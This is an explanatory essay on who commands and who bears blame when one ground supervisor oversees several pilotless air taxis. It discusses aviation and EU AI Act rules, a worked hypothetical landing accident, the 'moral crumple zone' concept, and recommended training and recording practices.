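Whether one person can command several aircraft depends on the decisions involved. A supervisor can accept or refuse three flights one after another before departure, and can usually divert one aircraft in cruise while the others wait. But the supervisor cannot exercise final authority over two aircraft that both need an order within five seconds, or over an error that raises no alarm, and would be commander in name only in those cases. An operator that wants one commander for several aircraft should therefore assign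 the urgent decisions elsewhere, such as to a reserve pilot or an automatic monitor.

### What the rules allow

| Rules | Who commands | Passengers with no pilot on board |
|---|---|---|
| US powered-lift rule, 2024 | A pilot on board | Not covered |
| ICAO standards, applicable since 26 November 2026 | A remote pilot-in-command, whom the operator designates | Not covered yet |
| Chinese operator certificates, 2025 | A certified company, with staff in a command centre | Approved, though EHang still cannot sell tickets to the public in Hefei |

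The US rule runs for ten years and requires pilots to qualify separately on each type of powered-lift aircraft. Wisk will need exemptions or a new rule before a supervisor on the ground can replace the pilot. In August 2025 the FAA proposed such a change for drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying beyond the operator's sight. Its draft would replace the individual pilot with an operations supervisor, who answers for all the company's flights, and flight coordinators, who watch them. The law can thus move responsibility from a pilot to an organisation, but the draft was written for work such as deliveries and surveys.

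According to ICAO, the new international standards require a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate for a remotely piloted flight. The standards cover international flights by certified aircraft. Most air taxi flights would be domestic, so the standards would apply to them only where countries choose to use them domestically.

The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025), which reproduces the operating standards, says that they "do not currently support" flights with people on board. When ICAO adopted the matching airworthiness standards in 2021, it described them as a baseline for cargo and aerial work and left passenger aircraft for later. Slides from an ICAO (2025) workshop show that the chapter on cabin crew is still only a heading, "Reserved for future use".

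Extending the standards to cover passengers would take more than filling in that chapter. Under the current standards, remote pilots choosing an emergency landing site are to put the safety of people on the ground ahead of recovering the aircraft. That is sensible for an aircraft with no one aboard, but it gives no guidance on how to weigh the safety of four passengers against that of a crowd.

The standards also allow the operator to delegate responsibility for starting, continuing, diverting or ending a flight only to the remote pilot-in-command and a flight dispatcher. Software can carry out a diversion, but under this wording it cannot be responsible for it.

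China has gone furthest in allowing passenger flights without a pilot on board. In March 2025 its aviation authority issued operator certificates for such flights to an EHang subsidiary and a joint venture in Hefei. A certificate makes the company answerable for how it runs its flights, but does not by itself settle whether anyone in the command centre has a captain's authority over a particular flight.

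### Articles 14 and 108 of the EU's AI Act

The main duty in Article 14 of the AI Act falls on developers, who must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system in a safe state. An aircraft in flight has few safe states, since it can hover only until its battery runs out.

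Article 14 does not bind aircraft makers directly, because the Act leaves aviation to its own regulators. But Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "into account" when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. This is weaker than a duty to apply them, and leaves the Commission and EASA room to decide what effective oversight means in an aircraft.

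The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, widened this connection. The original Article 108 covered the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. The amendments added the rules on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The rules on crews and operations help determine who oversees an aircraft and how that person trains, although lawmakers called the change a technical correction.

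Article 108 of the Act has applied since 27 July 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but they apply to aircraft only through aviation rules. The Act therefore sets no date by which an eVTOL maker must comply with Article 14. EASA's proposal for Levels 1 and 2 is a first step towards those aviation rules.

The amendments also let EU countries allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as uncrewed aircraft. The developer must first agree on a test plan with the authorities, and the country's rules must include "effective governance and accountability arrangements".

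### A landing on an occupied pad

Suppose a supervisor is watching three eVTOLs. The machine-learning landing system on one of them chooses a pad where a mechanic is working on a parked aircraft. The eVTOL is 12 metres above the parked aircraft and descending at 3 metres a second when a separate obstacle sensor sets off an alarm on the supervisor's screen, four seconds before impact.

The eVTOL takes 0.5 seconds to respond to an order and can then brake at 2 metres per second squared, so stopping takes

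3 × 0.5 + 3² / (2 × 2) = 3.75 metres

which it covers in 1.25 seconds at its current speed. The order takes another 0.3 seconds to travel over the command link. That leaves the supervisor

4 − 1.25 − 0.3 = 2.45 seconds

to read the alarm, find the right aircraft and order a climb. The supervisor takes three seconds. The eVTOL has barely begun to brake when it hits the parked aircraft at about 2.6 metres a second, and the mechanic is killed.

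Three seconds is a respectable time, between the average reaction times to a power loss in the Chinook and Super Puma simulators.

| Party | What it controlled | Time it had |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Whether to order a climb | 2.45 seconds |
| Operator | How many aircraft the supervisor watched, how supervisors trained, and whether someone at the site had to confirm that the pad was clear | Months |
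| Manufacturer | How the landing system was trained and checked, when the alarm sounded, and whether the aircraft could stop by itself | Years |
| Regulator | Whether to approve a design that relied on a person in the last seconds | The whole certification process, and any review after it |

The manufacturer's most important choice was what to do with the sensor signal. The signal reached the aircraft at least as early as it reached the supervisor. If the software had stopped the descent when the alarm sounded, the aircraft would have come to rest with more than 8 metres to spare. The manufacturer might have had a reason to send the signal to a person instead, such as frequent false alarms that would have cancelled good landings, but a sensor too unreliable to stop the aircraft is also a poor alarm for someone with 2.45 seconds to act.

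The operator could have prevented the accident more cheaply by having ground staff confirm that the pad was clear before the final descent. The regulator could have asked for trials that measured how long supervisors take to respond.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the supervisor's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued in 2019 that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her cases is Air France 447.

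The occupied-pad accident fits this description if blame falls mainly on the supervisor. The log would record an alarm, a working control and an order that came half a second too late. Someone who read only the log could easily conclude that the supervisor was slow. The World Economic Forum says more generally that a person can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome.

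A fatal crash in 2018 gives some evidence that people assign blame this way in real accidents, which a made-up accident cannot show. An Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures, its supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

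The driver had more control than the supervisor in the example, because she could have watched the road for the whole trip. Her case therefore shows that a person can be at fault and still get more than their share of the blame.

Responsibility for an accident can extend beyond the pilots to the manufacturer. Investigators traced the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, to Boeing's design decisions as well as the crews' actions. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge, but only after the second crash and years of investigation.

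Small changes to the occupied-pad example also change who deserves blame. If ground staff had told the supervisor two minutes earlier that the pad was occupied, and the supervisor had ignored them, much of the blame placed on the supervisor would be fair. If the supervisor had been asleep when the alarm sounded, that would be misconduct, but it might not have changed the outcome, since an alert supervisor also failed in the original example. Courts usually ask whether a person's fault caused the harm, but employers and the public may blame someone before that is settled.

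### Why a flight still needs a commander

A flight needs a named commander, even if that person risks unfair blame. Somebody has to be able to refuse a flight, declare an emergency or break a rule to save lives, and air traffic controllers need to know whose answer is final. When several people share a decision, each may assume that another is dealing with it. To prevent this during a handover between ground stations, the international standards keep the pilot handing over responsible until the other pilot confirms having control, and they allow only one station to control the aircraft at a time.

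This is a good argument for naming a commander, but a weaker one for making the commander answer for everything. Naming a commander establishes who decides during the flight, but blame for an accident should depend on what each party could have changed. In the example, the supervisor can be the commander and answer for accepting the flight and for ignoring any warning that came in time, while the operator and manufacturer answer for what happened in the last four seconds.

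Compensation can be paid before either question is answered. In Britain, for example, someone injured on the ground by an aircraft can usually claim from its owner without proving negligence. The mechanic's family would not have to show that the supervisor was slow. Rules like this make finding a culprit somewhat less urgent, but they also weaken one incentive to find out exactly what went wrong.

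### The case for a pilot aboard and the case for a supervisor

In its papers on uncrewed aircraft, the US Air Line Pilots Association argues that a pilot on board can see, hear, feel or smell trouble before any sensor reports it. A 2013 study for the FAA supports part of this argument, finding that airline crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five. Most are minor and never appear in accident statistics. But the study covered airliners, and an air taxi designed to fly itself might handle many of the same faults without help.

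The unions can also argue from accountability. A captain who can see the weather, the passengers and the landing site has the information needed to use a commander's legal authority. The European Cockpit Association's demand that people keep sole authority over decisions makes most sense for such a captain. In the occupied-pad example, avoiding the link delay would give a pilot on board only 0.3 seconds more after the alarm. The main advantage would come before the alarm, when the pilot could see the parked aircraft through the window and cancel the approach.

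Wisk divides the captain's work among specialists, and argues that it has not "removed humans from the equation entirely". Besides the supervisor, a fleet manager prepares and dispatches the aircraft, a hospitality manager answers passengers' calls, and a ground crew handles boarding. The supervisor can concentrate on the flight because others look after the passengers, and the ground crew may see an occupied pad sooner than a pilot could.

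Dividing these roles can make it unclear who decides. Suppose a passenger reports a smell of burning to the hospitality manager while the supervisor is dealing with another aircraft. The hospitality manager knows about the smell, the supervisor can control the aircraft, and the fleet manager may know that the nearest pad is full. One of them needs the final say, and all three need to know in advance who that is.

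### What to write down, train and record

Before the first flight, the operator should write down who is in command, which decisions the software may make alone, and which need a person's approval. The World Economic Forum suggests a further category for emergency decisions that the software makes alone and people review afterwards. The operator should also record a deadline for each task given to a person, such as 2.45 seconds for an order to climb, so that the operator and regulator can see whether the task is realistic.

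The operator should then test the deadline in training by showing supervisors the occupied pad in a simulator, without warning and while they are watching their usual number of aircraft, and recording their response times. If most of them need three seconds, the operator knows before any accident that the safeguard does not work, and continuing to rely on it would be the operator's decision. If nearly all of them respond in time, a much slower response in a real accident would count more heavily against the supervisor.

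Investigators also need records from both ends of the command link. The new standards provide for recorders on the aircraft and in the ground station. For the occupied-pad accident, these would have to capture:

- the camera pictures, the pad that the network chose and the software version
- when the aircraft raised the alarm and when it appeared on the supervisor's screen
- everything else on that screen, including requests from the other two aircraft
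- when the supervisor sent the order and when the aircraft received it

The aircraft's clock and the ground station's must agree closely. The supervisor missed the deadline by 0.55 seconds, so if the clocks differed by a second, no one could tell from the records whether the order was late.

With a frozen network, investigators can feed in the recorded images and see whether it chooses the same landing pad again. They can then remove the glare or the parked aircraft from the images to find out what caused the error. If the network keeps learning in service, they also need a copy of its weights from when it chose the pad.

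These records may not be available to a court. Under the standards reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, countries must generally reserve cockpit-style recordings of an accident for the safety investigation, so that people are not afraid to speak openly. A separate ICAO standard lets a national authority release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Without such a decision, a supervisor on trial might be unable to use the recording that shows how little time there was. Written deadlines and training results matter partly because they exist before the accident and do not depend on the recorders.
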